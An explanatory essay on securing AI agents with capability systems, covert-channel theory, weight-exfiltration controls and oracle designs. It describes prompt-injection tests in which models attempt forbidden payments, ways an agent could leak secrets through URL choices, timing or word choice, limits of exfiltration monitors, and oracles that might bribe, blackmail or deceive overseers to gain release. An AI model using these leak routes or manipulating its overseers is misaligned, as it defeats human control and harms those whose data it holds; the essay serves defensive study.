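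Alice has to plan ahead to be able to take a capability back, because she can't remove the assistant's reference to the repository once it holds one. Miller and colleagues describe a solution from 1974, in which she gives the assistant a reference to a small forwarding program and keeps the switch that turns it off. Turning it off ends access for the assistant and for anyone it passed the reference to. Tokens are harder to revoke if a service can validate them without contacting anyone. Subramanian and Sengupta would accept the delay of an online check in most cases.

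### What a read-only folder may contain

Attenuation alone doesn't guarantee that read-only access stays read-only. If Alice cuts her reference down to "read" before passing it to the assistant, the assistant can't build it up again. But this rule limits only what the assistant can make from the references it already has, and it may find new ones that allow writing.

In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a directory is a list of names, each with a capability attached. A program that looks up a name gets a copy of its capability, whose rights are separate from the rights on the directory. Suppose Alice gives the assistant a read-only reference to a project folder that contains a read-write reference to the login code. The assistant can look up that entry and then change the login code, without forging a reference or adding rights to one. Somebody who could already change the login code put that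 reference in the folder, perhaps for a colleague.

Agents run into the same difficulty with ordinary text. Alice's mailbox probably contains links that let anyone who has them edit a document, a few password-reset messages, and perhaps an access key that a colleague once sent. Each is a string that gives a right to whoever presents it. An assistant that has a web browser and read-only access to her mail could use them all.

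### Boebert's attack

In 1984 W. E. Boebert used this weakness to argue that no computer on which capabilities alone control access to storage can enforce the rule against writing down. Miller and colleagues reconstruct the argument. Take a program with low clearance and one with high clearance, and a block of memory at each level. A trusted component hands out capabilities on request, strictly by the Bell–LaPadula rules of no reading up and no writing down. The attack has four steps:

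1. The low program asks for a capability to write to the low memory and gets it.
2. It stores that capability in the low memory, where it is allowed to write.
3. The high program reads the low memory, as it is allowed to, and picks up the capability.
4. The high program reads a secret from the high memory and uses the capability to copy it into the low memory.

The trusted component would have refused a request from the high program for this capability. The high program never had to make one, because the low program had left the capability where the high program could get it. The component applied the rules only when it issued capabilities, and programs could then pass them anywhere they could pass data.

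In 1989 Li Gong cited Boebert's paper as showing that a classic capability system can't enforce the rule, and the paper led some researchers to add extra access checks to their capability systems to make up for the supposed flaw.

### Two replies

Miller and colleagues agree that the attack works on the machine Boebert described. Their objection is that he assumed programs can send capabilities anywhere they can send data, which isn't true of most capability systems. The Chicago Magic Number Machine, a project begun in 1967, already had separate registers and separate memory segments for the two, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. On a machine like that, reading data and fetching capabilities are different operations, and a system can permit one without the other. The trusted component then hands out at most these rights:

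| | Low memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|
| Low program | read and write data, fetch and store capabilities | write data |
| High program | read data | read and write data, fetch and store capabilities |

The attack now fails at step 3, because the high program may read the data in the low memory but can't fetch the capability stored there.

This is secure but awkward for Alice's project folder. If the assistant may read only data, it can't follow any of the references in the folder, so it can't open the files they point to. KeyKOS, the operating system that Hardy worked on, and its successor EROS had a more convenient answer, which is to let the program fetch references but weaken them on the way out. Heiser (2002) summarises the rule in lecture notes on EROS. Any capability that a program fetches through a *weak* capability becomes read-only and weak itself. In symbols, if a folder contains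 $(o, R)$, a program that fetches it through a weak reference receives

$$(o,\ R \cap \{\text{read}\},\ \text{weak}).$$

The result is weak too, so the same thing happens at every later fetch. By induction, a program that starts with only weak capabilities and receives no others can never hold one that permits writing. Alice's assistant can follow the references from the project folder to the login code and read the code, but can't change it.

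In 2000, Shapiro and Weber published a proof that EROS can confine a program, meaning the program can pass on information or access only through channels its user has approved. Miller and colleagues say the result covers any capability system that controls the transfer of data separately from the transfer of capabilities, and that such a system can also enforce the rule against writing down. Intuitively, the system can be pictured as a graph, with programs and objects as points and capabilities as arrows. A program can pass a capability only to something it already has a capability for. If no path connects a group of programs to the outside, they can't create one through anything they send one another. This holds even if all the programs are hostile and work together, so it applies to an AI model with bad goals as well as to one that an outsider has hijacked.

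The proof covers the design of the mechanism. In a talk on EROS, Shapiro (2004) said that the confinement mechanism had been verified but that its implementation had not been and would not be. A bug in the code could therefore still let a program escape confinement. Controlling references also does not prevent programs from communicating through covert channels.

Weak capabilities also depend on reading being harmless. When asked on a mailing list whether the code behind a read-only capability might secretly save data and so leak it, Shapiro (2005) answered that for EROS to treat a capability and everything reached through it as read-only, the capability must refer to a type of object that the kernel, the core of the operating system, implements itself. The kernel's developers know what reading a page of memory does, but they can't know what sending a message to another program will do, because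 that program can respond to a "read" request in any way.

Alice's assistant will rarely satisfy this condition. Most agent tools are programs, many of them running on other companies' servers, and a tool described as only reading an issue is read-only only if its author wrote it that way. So Alice could have a near-guarantee of read-only access for a folder of files on her own machine, but for the tools she would mostly rely on their documentation.

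The keys in Alice's mailbox are a worse problem, because both replies work only if the system can recognise a capability. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result holds wherever it can't, as in simple *password capability* systems, where a capability is just a string that is hard to guess. An edit link in an email is such a string. A kernel can prevent a program from fetching a capability that the kernel itself issued, but it can't identify which characters in an email another company's server will accept as a key. A filter that removed keys before the assistant read the mail would miss some. Giving the assistant no connection to any service that would accept a key is more reliable, since this works even for keys that nobody knew were there, but it means the assistant can't have a browser.

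### Permission and authority

Even if Alice closes all these gaps, the assistant may still be able to get code merged. Suppose it can read the repository and comment on proposed changes but has no permission to change the code. If the team also runs a bot that merges any proposed change when somebody comments "approved", the assistant can change the code by posting that comment.

*Robust Composition*, Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly with the references it holds. Authority is everything it can bring about, including what other programs do in response. The thesis extends Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to a principle of least authority because, according to the authority-delegation-garden-patch summary, privileges form webs in which one leads to another.

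An assistant's authority can also be narrower than the permissions of the programs it acts through. If the assistant is given a reference to a program that can write anywhere in a log file but only ever adds lines at the end, the assistant can add lines but can't erase existing ones. Alice's forwarding program works on the same principle.

An analyst can find an upper limit on the assistant's authority by following every path from its references and assuming that each program on the way obeys every request. Shapiro describes whether EROS can enforce a given policy as a decidable question, so the analyst can always get an answer about how references may spread. For a whole team, the answer is likely to be too pessimistic to use. Alice reads the assistant's summaries and can merge anything, so treating her like one of those programs would count merging as within the assistant's authority. The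 assistant's real authority depends on what the bot checks and how readily Alice believes what the assistant tells her.

Alice can fix the bot by making it check who wrote the comment, but nobody can program the same check into Alice. An assistant with only read permission can still influence her decisions, so it has some authority over the repository.

### Agent frameworks and the same old compiler

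Agent developers commonly use ready-made frameworks to connect a model to its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three of them for confused deputies: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. In the paper, "capability gate" means a list of the tools an agent may call, not an unforgeable reference. The paper examines whether, after the model requests a tool call, the framework checks that this call is allowed with these particular values, and refuses if in doubt.

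By default, none of the three does. All of them limit which tools the model can call, but the first two generally run the chosen tool with whatever values the model supplies. Developers who want human approval have to build it in. Stripe's toolkit also restricts what its access key can do, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount and customer. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

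To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated shop with a tool for changing the bank account that receives its income, and fed LangChain a fixed model output that named an attacker's account. LangChain made the change. A similar test with LlamaIndex gave the same result. The framework is in the position of Tymshare's operating system, which checked that the compiler was allowed to write to SYSX but not on whose behalf it was writing.

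Real models vary widely in how often they would request such a call. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests of 27 models, the injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The tests ran in a sandbox, where these attempts could do no harm.

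Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small reference monitor between the model and the tools. It refuses any tool its policy doesn't list and any value, such as an account number, that isn't on an approved list. Payments must also stay under a ceiling and carry an identifier that prevents the same payment from running twice. A person or ordinary software must write the policy, and nothing in it may come from a model's output, because an injection that corrupted the request could corrupt the policy too.

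| Test of ScopeGate | Unauthorised calls | Allowed through |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written attempts to slip past the checks | 48 | 0 |
| An attacking model, told the reason for each refusal, over 40 rounds | 29 | 0 |
| Latam-GPT as a payment agent, 10 trials | 10 | 0 |

In the 40 rounds, the attacking model also produced nine malformed requests and two harmless ones, which ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls. The hand-written attempts exposed a bug in an earlier version, which let through a payment whose amount was "not a number". Checking whether that value is above the ceiling returns false, so a simple check doesn't block the payment.

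Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the monitor and most of the attacks, and 29 attempts by one model is a small sample, so the zeroes are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against a determined attacker. The design is more persuasive, because checking whether an account is on a list takes very little code.

ScopeGate still keeps the name of a resource separate from the right to use it. Hardy saw this separation as one sign of poor design in Tymshare's system. If the approved list contains two merchants' accounts, an injected message can redirect one merchant's income to the other, and the check will pass because both accounts are on the list. In a capability design, the first merchant's request would arrive with a reference to that merchant's account, and the payment tool would accept only that reference.

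## Leaks through queries and shared resources

Suppose Alice removes every reference that would let her assistant send or change anything, so it can only read. It may still be able to pass on her secrets, because whoever runs a website it reads can see which pages it requested, and other programs on the same computer may detect when it is busy.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants to run someone else's program, the "service", on private data. Even if the service can open only what the customer gives it, it may do its job badly or pass the data to the service's owner. Bad work leaves evidence because the results are wrong, but a leak generally leaves none. Lampson calls preventing the leak the *confinement problem*. A solution may stop some programs from working, but it must keep every program from leaking, including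 one written to leak.

Some of his examples are simple, such as a service that writes the data into its owner's directory. Others are less obvious. The owner needs a copy of the bill, so the service could encode part of the data in the amount charged. A strict format for bills can cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not easily to zero.

A service can leak information with only read permission. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. If the service may read a file that its owner may write to, the owner can find out whether the service has it open by trying to open it for writing. Each attempt gives the owner one bit, which the service chooses by opening or closing the file. This changes the file's lock, which the access matrix doesn't list, but not the file itself.

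Lampson sorts the channels into three categories:

| Category | Lampson's example | A similar route for Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: something one program can set and another can check | the lock on a file | the mark that tells colleagues who is viewing a shared document |
| Legitimate: an output the program needs for its job | the bill | the web address it asks for |
| Covert: something not intended for communication at all | the program's effect on the speed of the system | how busy it keeps a shared test server |

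The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, uses the term "covert channel" more widely. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* covers both storage channels, such as the file lock, and timing channels, such as the system's speed.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but an isolated program couldn't even call the operating system. Lampson's more practical rule lets a confined program call other programs if they are trusted or also confined. The operating system has to be trusted, and it can block storage channels one by one. For example, it can block the file lock channel by giving the reader a private copy as soon as someone else wants to write.

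For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposes *masking*, which means that the customer decides everything the program puts into them. Customers would therefore write their own bills, and Lampson points out that industrial purchase orders already work this way, since the seller can refuse the order. To mask the program's effect on the system's speed, the operating system would have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk accesses until its behaviour matched what the customer specified. That can be inefficient. A customer who can accept some leakage can instead limit how fast it happens, which is less wasteful.

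### A request is also an output

When Alice's assistant opens a web page, it sends the server a request that contains the page's address. The server needs that address to return the page, and its owner can keep a record of what the assistant asked for.

The standard for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, calls a request method "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET, the usual method for fetching a page, is safe. But a safe request can still reveal private information, and the standard warns that a GET address built from what a user typed into a form may contain sensitive data. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that maintains many internet standards, defines another safe method, which sends a whole query to the server as the request's content. If Alice's monitor allowed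 only safe methods, it would help keep her assistant from changing websites, but the assistant could still send them her secrets in its requests.

A list of allowed addresses limits the leak but doesn't stop it. If the assistant may choose among $N$ addresses, its choice can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits, and $k$ requests can carry

$$k \log_2 N \ \text{bits}.$$

An agent that chooses each request from a list of 1,024 addresses can leak 10 bits per request. In 26 requests it can leak 260 bits, enough for a 256-bit cryptographic key, even if every page on the list is harmless. It can leak more through the number and timing of its requests.

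To use this channel, someone has to see the requests and know what each choice stands for. An outsider who hijacks the assistant could include the code in the hijacking message. A planner with bad goals would need a partner who sees the requests and can work out the code. The assistant won't spell out a key by mistake, but it might well paste a clause from the confidential contract into a search engine to check whether the wording is standard.

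If the model can compose addresses freely, a single address may be long enough to hold the whole key, which is why Google's Chrome browser checks addresses that the model has written. Masking would be stricter. If Alice fixes in advance which pages the assistant fetches, in what order and when, the requests reveal nothing about her private files. She could also download the team's entire issue tracker before the assistant sees anything private, and then disconnect the assistant. It could then read any issue without revealing to the server which one. This takes storage and works only for material that she can copy in full and that doesn't go out of date quickly.

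Label rules give a similar result if the monitor treats each fetch as a message to whoever runs the server. Once the assistant has read Alice's private list, the permitted flow rule bars it from browsing public sites. Most people would find this restriction annoying.

### How long a secret takes to leak

The *capacity* of a channel is the highest rate at which a sender can get information through it with as few errors as desired. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that for a channel whose uses don't affect one another it equals

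$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $X$ is the sender's input and $Y$ is what the receiver observes. The entropy $H(X)$ is the receiver's uncertainty about $X$, in bits, before observing $Y$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The maximum is over all the ways the sender could choose inputs.

Noise lowers a channel's capacity but rarely to zero. Suppose a channel carries one binary signal per second and interference flips 45% of the signals. Its capacity is $1 - h(0.45)$, or about 0.007 bits per signal, where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. Sending a 256-bit key then takes about 35,000 signals, or roughly ten hours. Lampson similarly noted that any nonzero effect a program has on the system's speed can carry a message reliably, given a suitable code.

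A secret of $S$ bits takes about $S/C$ seconds to leak through a channel with a capacity of $C$ bits per second. The table compares this time for a key, a 30-kilobyte contract, and one terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

| Capacity | 256-bit key | 30-kilobyte contract | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 4 weeks | 2.5 million years |
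| 1 bit per second | about 4 minutes | 3 days | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | 40 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 1 million bits per second | under a millisecond | a quarter of a second | 3 months |

A limit on the rate therefore protects weights far better than it protects keys. A limit of about 250,000 bits per second would make stealing a terabyte of weights take a year, but it would still let nearly a thousand keys leak every second.

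Leak rates also add up across agents, so the limit has to apply to the total. If ten thousand agents each leak a different part of the weights at one bit per second, the terabyte gets out in 25 years instead of 250,000.

It is better to keep small secrets away from the agent, or to replace them often. If a 256-bit key changes every two minutes, a leak of one bit per second reveals at most 120 bits before the key expires, and the remaining 136 are far too many to guess.

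### Why systems tolerate some leakage

The Orange Book dates from August 1983, and the Defense Department adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. It accepts that secure computers will leak a little. Its chapter on covert channels gives three thresholds:

- A capacity above 100 bits per second is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak as fast as a common device produced output.
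- A capacity below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Where possible, the trusted computing base should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can notice a serious leak and respond.

These thresholds make some sense for documents but are much too high for keys, because a channel just below the third threshold can still leak a key in 43 minutes.

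The reasons for not demanding zero leakage are mostly practical. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* says that some slow channels are deeply ingrained in a system's design, and that reducing a channel's rate often slows the computer for legitimate users. Purdue University's slides on a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner describe closing timing channels by showing each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. It is unclear whether this can work, since users also have a sense of time from outside the system. Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels at little expense, but that closing covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

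Fixing bugs doesn't help much either, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains. For example, a scheduler that shares a processor fairly inevitably gives one program less time when another is busy. Designers also can't be sure they have found every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity.

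A person with a high clearance who wants to leak secrets doesn't need any of these channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* deals mainly with Trojan horses, untrusted programs that a malicious user introduces and that then run at a higher level than the user could reach. An agent with bad goals is in much the same position, except that nobody has to have planned it. A more capable agent may also find channels that the designers missed, so a limit on all traffic out of the building is more dependable than closing a list of known channels.

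### Rate limits for model weights

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, a thief must either move them quickly and stand out or move them slowly and give security staff more time to respond. Anthropic expected to eventually lower the limits enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken far into its systems. In the accompanying technical report, Anthropic calls the control experimental and says that it may eventually be necessary to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

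Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still lists the controls, now for "multi-terabyte" weights. None of the three documents gives the actual rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. According to the February report, the company's protections are also not designed to withstand sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is designed for those stronger attackers. It requires the weights to be kept in an enclave with a fixed limit on outbound data. Each organisation sets the limit based on the size of its model, so that stealing the weights would take too long. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. To stay within the limit, an organisation might delete a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. The approach assumes that the weights are much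 larger than the outputs that need to leave, and the standard requires other controls if they aren't.

A company that sells access to its model has to send out a lot of data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a thief who controls the server that runs a model and hides the weights in its answers to customers. The company can recompute answers on a trusted machine and look for differences. For one model, this check reduced what a thief could hide to under 0.5% of the original amount. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then a newer model may have made it much less valuable. However, 0.5% of a terabyte a day is still over 400,000 bits per second, enough to leak a key almost instantly.

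Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) draw the same distinction in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Their improved monitor combines evidence from many answers, but over 250 answers it missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or piece of a word). They conclude that limiting leaks to such rates could slow the theft of weights enough but wouldn't prevent the theft of small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a key takes about 8,500 tokens, or a dozen or so pages of text, while leaking a terabyte takes more than 250 trillion tokens.

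Both checks test whether a server's output differs from what the model would have produced. Rinberg and colleagues say theirs gives no protection if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. For the same reason, it wouldn't catch a planner that encoded information in its choice of words.

AI companies also have valuable secrets that are small. RAND, a US research organisation, notes that ideas for making training more efficient can leak through conversations or a visible screen, and that a theft could save a rival years of work. An agent that does AI research has to know some of these ideas to be useful. Each might take only a few paragraphs to describe, so a data limit designed for terabytes does little to stop the agent from passing them on.

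Stricter isolation is possible, but it limits how a system can be used. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres with strict partitions and links that physically carry data in only one direction. These centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

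### Measuring what leaks

Noninterference allows no leakage, so even a working login page violates it. *Quantitative information flow* is the study of how much an observer learns. One measure is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ from the definition of capacity, where $X$ is now the secret and $Y$ is everything the observer sees.

Mutual information measures average leakage, so two programs with the same value can carry very different risks. Suppose one program always reveals the same 32 bits of a 256-bit key, and a second reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise nothing. Both leak 32 bits on average. The first leaves 224 bits unknown, so the key is still safe, while the second gives an attacker the complete key with probability 1/8.

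Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist, argued in 2009 for measuring instead how much the observation improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before the observation, the best guess succeeds with probability $V(X) = \max_x p(x)$. Afterwards, the average chance of success is

$$V(X \mid Y) = \sum_y \max_x \, p(x)\, p(y \mid x),$$

and the leakage is $\log_2 \frac{V(X \mid Y)}{V(X)}$ bits. By this measure the first program leaks 32 bits and the second 253.

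Under the new measure, the leakage is at most $\log_2 N$ bits if the observer can see only $N$ different outcomes. Since $p(y \mid x)$ is never more than 1, each term of the sum is at most $V(X)$, so the sum is at most $N \cdot V(X)$.

That is the limit from the list of allowed addresses, and its derivation doesn't depend on how the program chooses its outputs. The limit therefore holds for an agent of any ability with any goals, provided that $N$ counts everything the observer can see, including timing. If Alice allows five requests from a list of 1,024 addresses, at fixed times, the assistant can leak at most 50 bits, so her 256-bit key would remain secure.

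The number of bits leaked doesn't measure how much they matter, though. If the contract in Alice's mailbox is an offer to buy her company, whether the board has accepted it is a one-bit secret, and a single request is enough to reveal it. Later versions of the measure let the analyst assign a value to each correct or partly correct guess, but someone has to know in advance which facts matter.

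## Agents that only answer questions

Even a one-bit leak needs a request that an outsider can see. Suppose Alice rules out such requests too, by copying everything the assistant needs onto a computer with no network connection. The assistant can then change only the text on her screen.

Researchers call an AI that can only answer questions an *oracle*. *Tool AI* is a looser term for an AI that does only informational work, such as classification or prediction, while people approve and carry out every action.

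### The last change permission

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. Making the goals of an AI much more intelligent than people safe had proved harder than expected, and they considered oracles as a way to use such an AI without doing that first. They looked at controls such as physical isolation, limits on the oracle's knowledge and attempts to shape its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

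The main difficulty is that people read the agent's answers and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists ways an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could exploit this. It could pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail its users, or give answers whose effects eventually lead to its release. The paper also mentions informal games in which one person played the oracle and surprisingly often persuaded another, playing its supervisor, to release it.

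Armstrong and O'Rourke's model of the problem is deliberately pessimistic. The oracle can choose among many ordinary answers and at least one answer, $e$, that leads to its release and the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward and is clever enough to find $e$ will choose it. Stronger containment doesn't help, because the oracle sends $e$ through the one channel that Alice has to keep open. They therefore change what the oracle is rewarded for.

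### An answer that nobody reads

Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only for answers that no person ever sees. It works like this:

1. Alice asks for a number $F$ that software can look up later, such as her company's sales in June.
2. The oracle commits to an answer $o$.
3. A random device hides the answer with a small probability $\varepsilon$.
4. If the device hides the answer, an automatic system waits until June is over, looks up the sales and pays the oracle a reward $S(F, o)$ that depends on how close it was.
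5. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows Alice the answer.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore

$$\varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid \text{hidden}] + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0.$$

Suppose the device hides one answer in a hundred. An honest forecast would score 0.9 on average. A manipulative message would score only 0.1 as a forecast, but it would persuade anyone who read it to give the oracle a perfect score of 1.

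| Answer | Expected reward if Alice reads the answer and then scores it | Expected reward for a counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 0.9 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Manipulative message | 1 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

The message would still work on Alice, but the oracle gains nothing from this because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time she reads it.

The scoring rule makes the honest forecast the best one. With the rule $S = -(F-o)^2$, the expected score of a hidden answer is

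$$-\mathrm{Var}(F \mid \text{hidden}) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{hidden}] - o\big)^2.$$

The oracle can't affect the variance, since nobody reads the answer, so it does best by setting $o$ to the expected value of $F$.

An oracle scored only on answers that nobody reads learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's actual profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle scored on published answers would do best by predicting 10.5, which would raise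 the profit by 75% and make the prediction exactly right, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the answer is sometimes more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. If the oracle predicts that someone will break in through the login page, Alice can fix the page. The paper also describes a variant in which answers disappear only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so real users still receive every answer.

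The design has several limitations. The automatic system has to be able to check the answer without help. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone runs the trial when the answer is hidden. Alice also must not ask a second oracle the same question after losing the first answer. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Learning is also slow if only one answer in a hundred is hidden, because the oracle gets feedback only on those answers.

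A more basic limitation is that the argument assumes an oracle that cares only about its reward in the current episode. If training left the model with another goal, such as getting a particular piece of code merged, it may give up its tiny expected reward to influence Alice in the 99% of cases where she reads the answer. The design removes one motive for manipulation, but a model with a different motive still has the change permission.

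Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the oracle to a list of answers that people have judged safe, in the extreme case only "yes" and "no". This protects users whatever the oracle's goals, provided that the list really is safe. Combining answers can remove that protection. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, Alice might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Unless she can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the two oracles could collude on a dangerous 10-bit message. A short list also doesn't protect Alice from a dishonest "yes" if that answer decides whether she sells her company.

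### An agent in a locked room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) also try to remove the motive, but by controlling when the agent's actions can affect the world. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

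BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Taking over the world would therefore come too late to increase that reward.

The agent has to learn this, though, and it could learn something false that fits its experience equally well. Suppose it believes that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell, rather than the number the operator typed. The two have always matched, so the agent can't tell from past observations which belief is right. An agent that believes its reward is the number in the cell might trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can behave unsafely even when a diagram of what can cause what looks safe.

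Their remedy is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ memory cells gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, 30 extra cells make a model about a billion times less likely at the start. Tracking the outside world while the door is shut should take extra memory, so the penalty favours models in which the outside world does not change until the episode ends.

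A model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. Let $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ be the model that the agent finds most probable at the start of episode $i$. The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\exists\, i_0\ \forall\, i > i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big] = 1.$$

With a harsh enough memory penalty (a small enough $\beta$), the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on benign models can be made as close to 1 as desired. The proof starts from the fact that the agent's chosen model eventually becomes accurate about the results of the agent's own behaviour. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. From some episode on, a small enough $\beta$ probably rules out every model that needs more memory than the true one, which leaves only benign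 models.

The assumption about memory is the weakest part. In support of it, Cohen and colleagues found that, among well-performing programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. That fits the general idea but is little evidence about models of a room and a planet. The theorem also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the true world is among the models the agent considers. To meet the second of these assumptions, the agent would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could run it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a later version of the work, keeps the assumption about memory and describes the algorithm as equally intractable.

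The companion theorem is that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. But reward comes from an operator who can be fooled, so the agent has reason to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people could discover it and try again. They take blackmail more seriously, since an agent that doesn't care about the outside world has no reason to call off a threat to harm it. They reply that the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

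That reply works against a threat the operator recognises, but not against a faulty bridge design that the operator takes out of the room in good faith. The agent is indifferent to whether the bridge stands. The theorem also doesn't give a value for $i_0$, so an operator can't use it to tell whether today's episode is safe.

### Scientist AI

Both of these designs use an agent that pursues reward but ensure that it gains nothing from influencing people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that doesn't pursue anything. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the ways a system can act on the world. In their view, an AI needs all three to pose a danger of escaping human control. Their *Scientist AI* would be intelligent but have no goals, and its affordances would be few because it could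 only output probabilities.

One part of the system, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data. The other, the inference machine, estimates the probability of a possible answer $Y$ to a question $X$ by averaging over the theories, weighted by how plausible each one is. The data and the starting assumptions determine one correct probability for any question, so a fully trained system could not pick a different one for its effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that probability, and so to make it safer.

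Ordinary language models are a poor basis for an agent that only answers questions because they learn to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes lie. If Bob left the comment "this function is safe" in Alice's repository, a Scientist AI would take it as a fact only that Bob wrote those words. It would treat whether the function is safe as a separate, unobserved fact and estimate its probability from all the evidence.

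One proposed use is checking other agents' actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a software patch. An ordinary program around the predictor, called a *scaffold*, holds the assigned goal and proposes to install the patch, and the predictor estimates what would happen. If the probability of harm exceeds a threshold that people have set, the system refuses. In this role, the predictor would be part of a reference monitor and therefore of the trusted computing base.

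Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Its main requirement is that nothing in training may depend on what happens after people use the predictions. Developers couldn't reward the system for good outcomes, or even choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release. The result is the bound

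$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R.$$

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, when predictors are picked at random from those that training could start from. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

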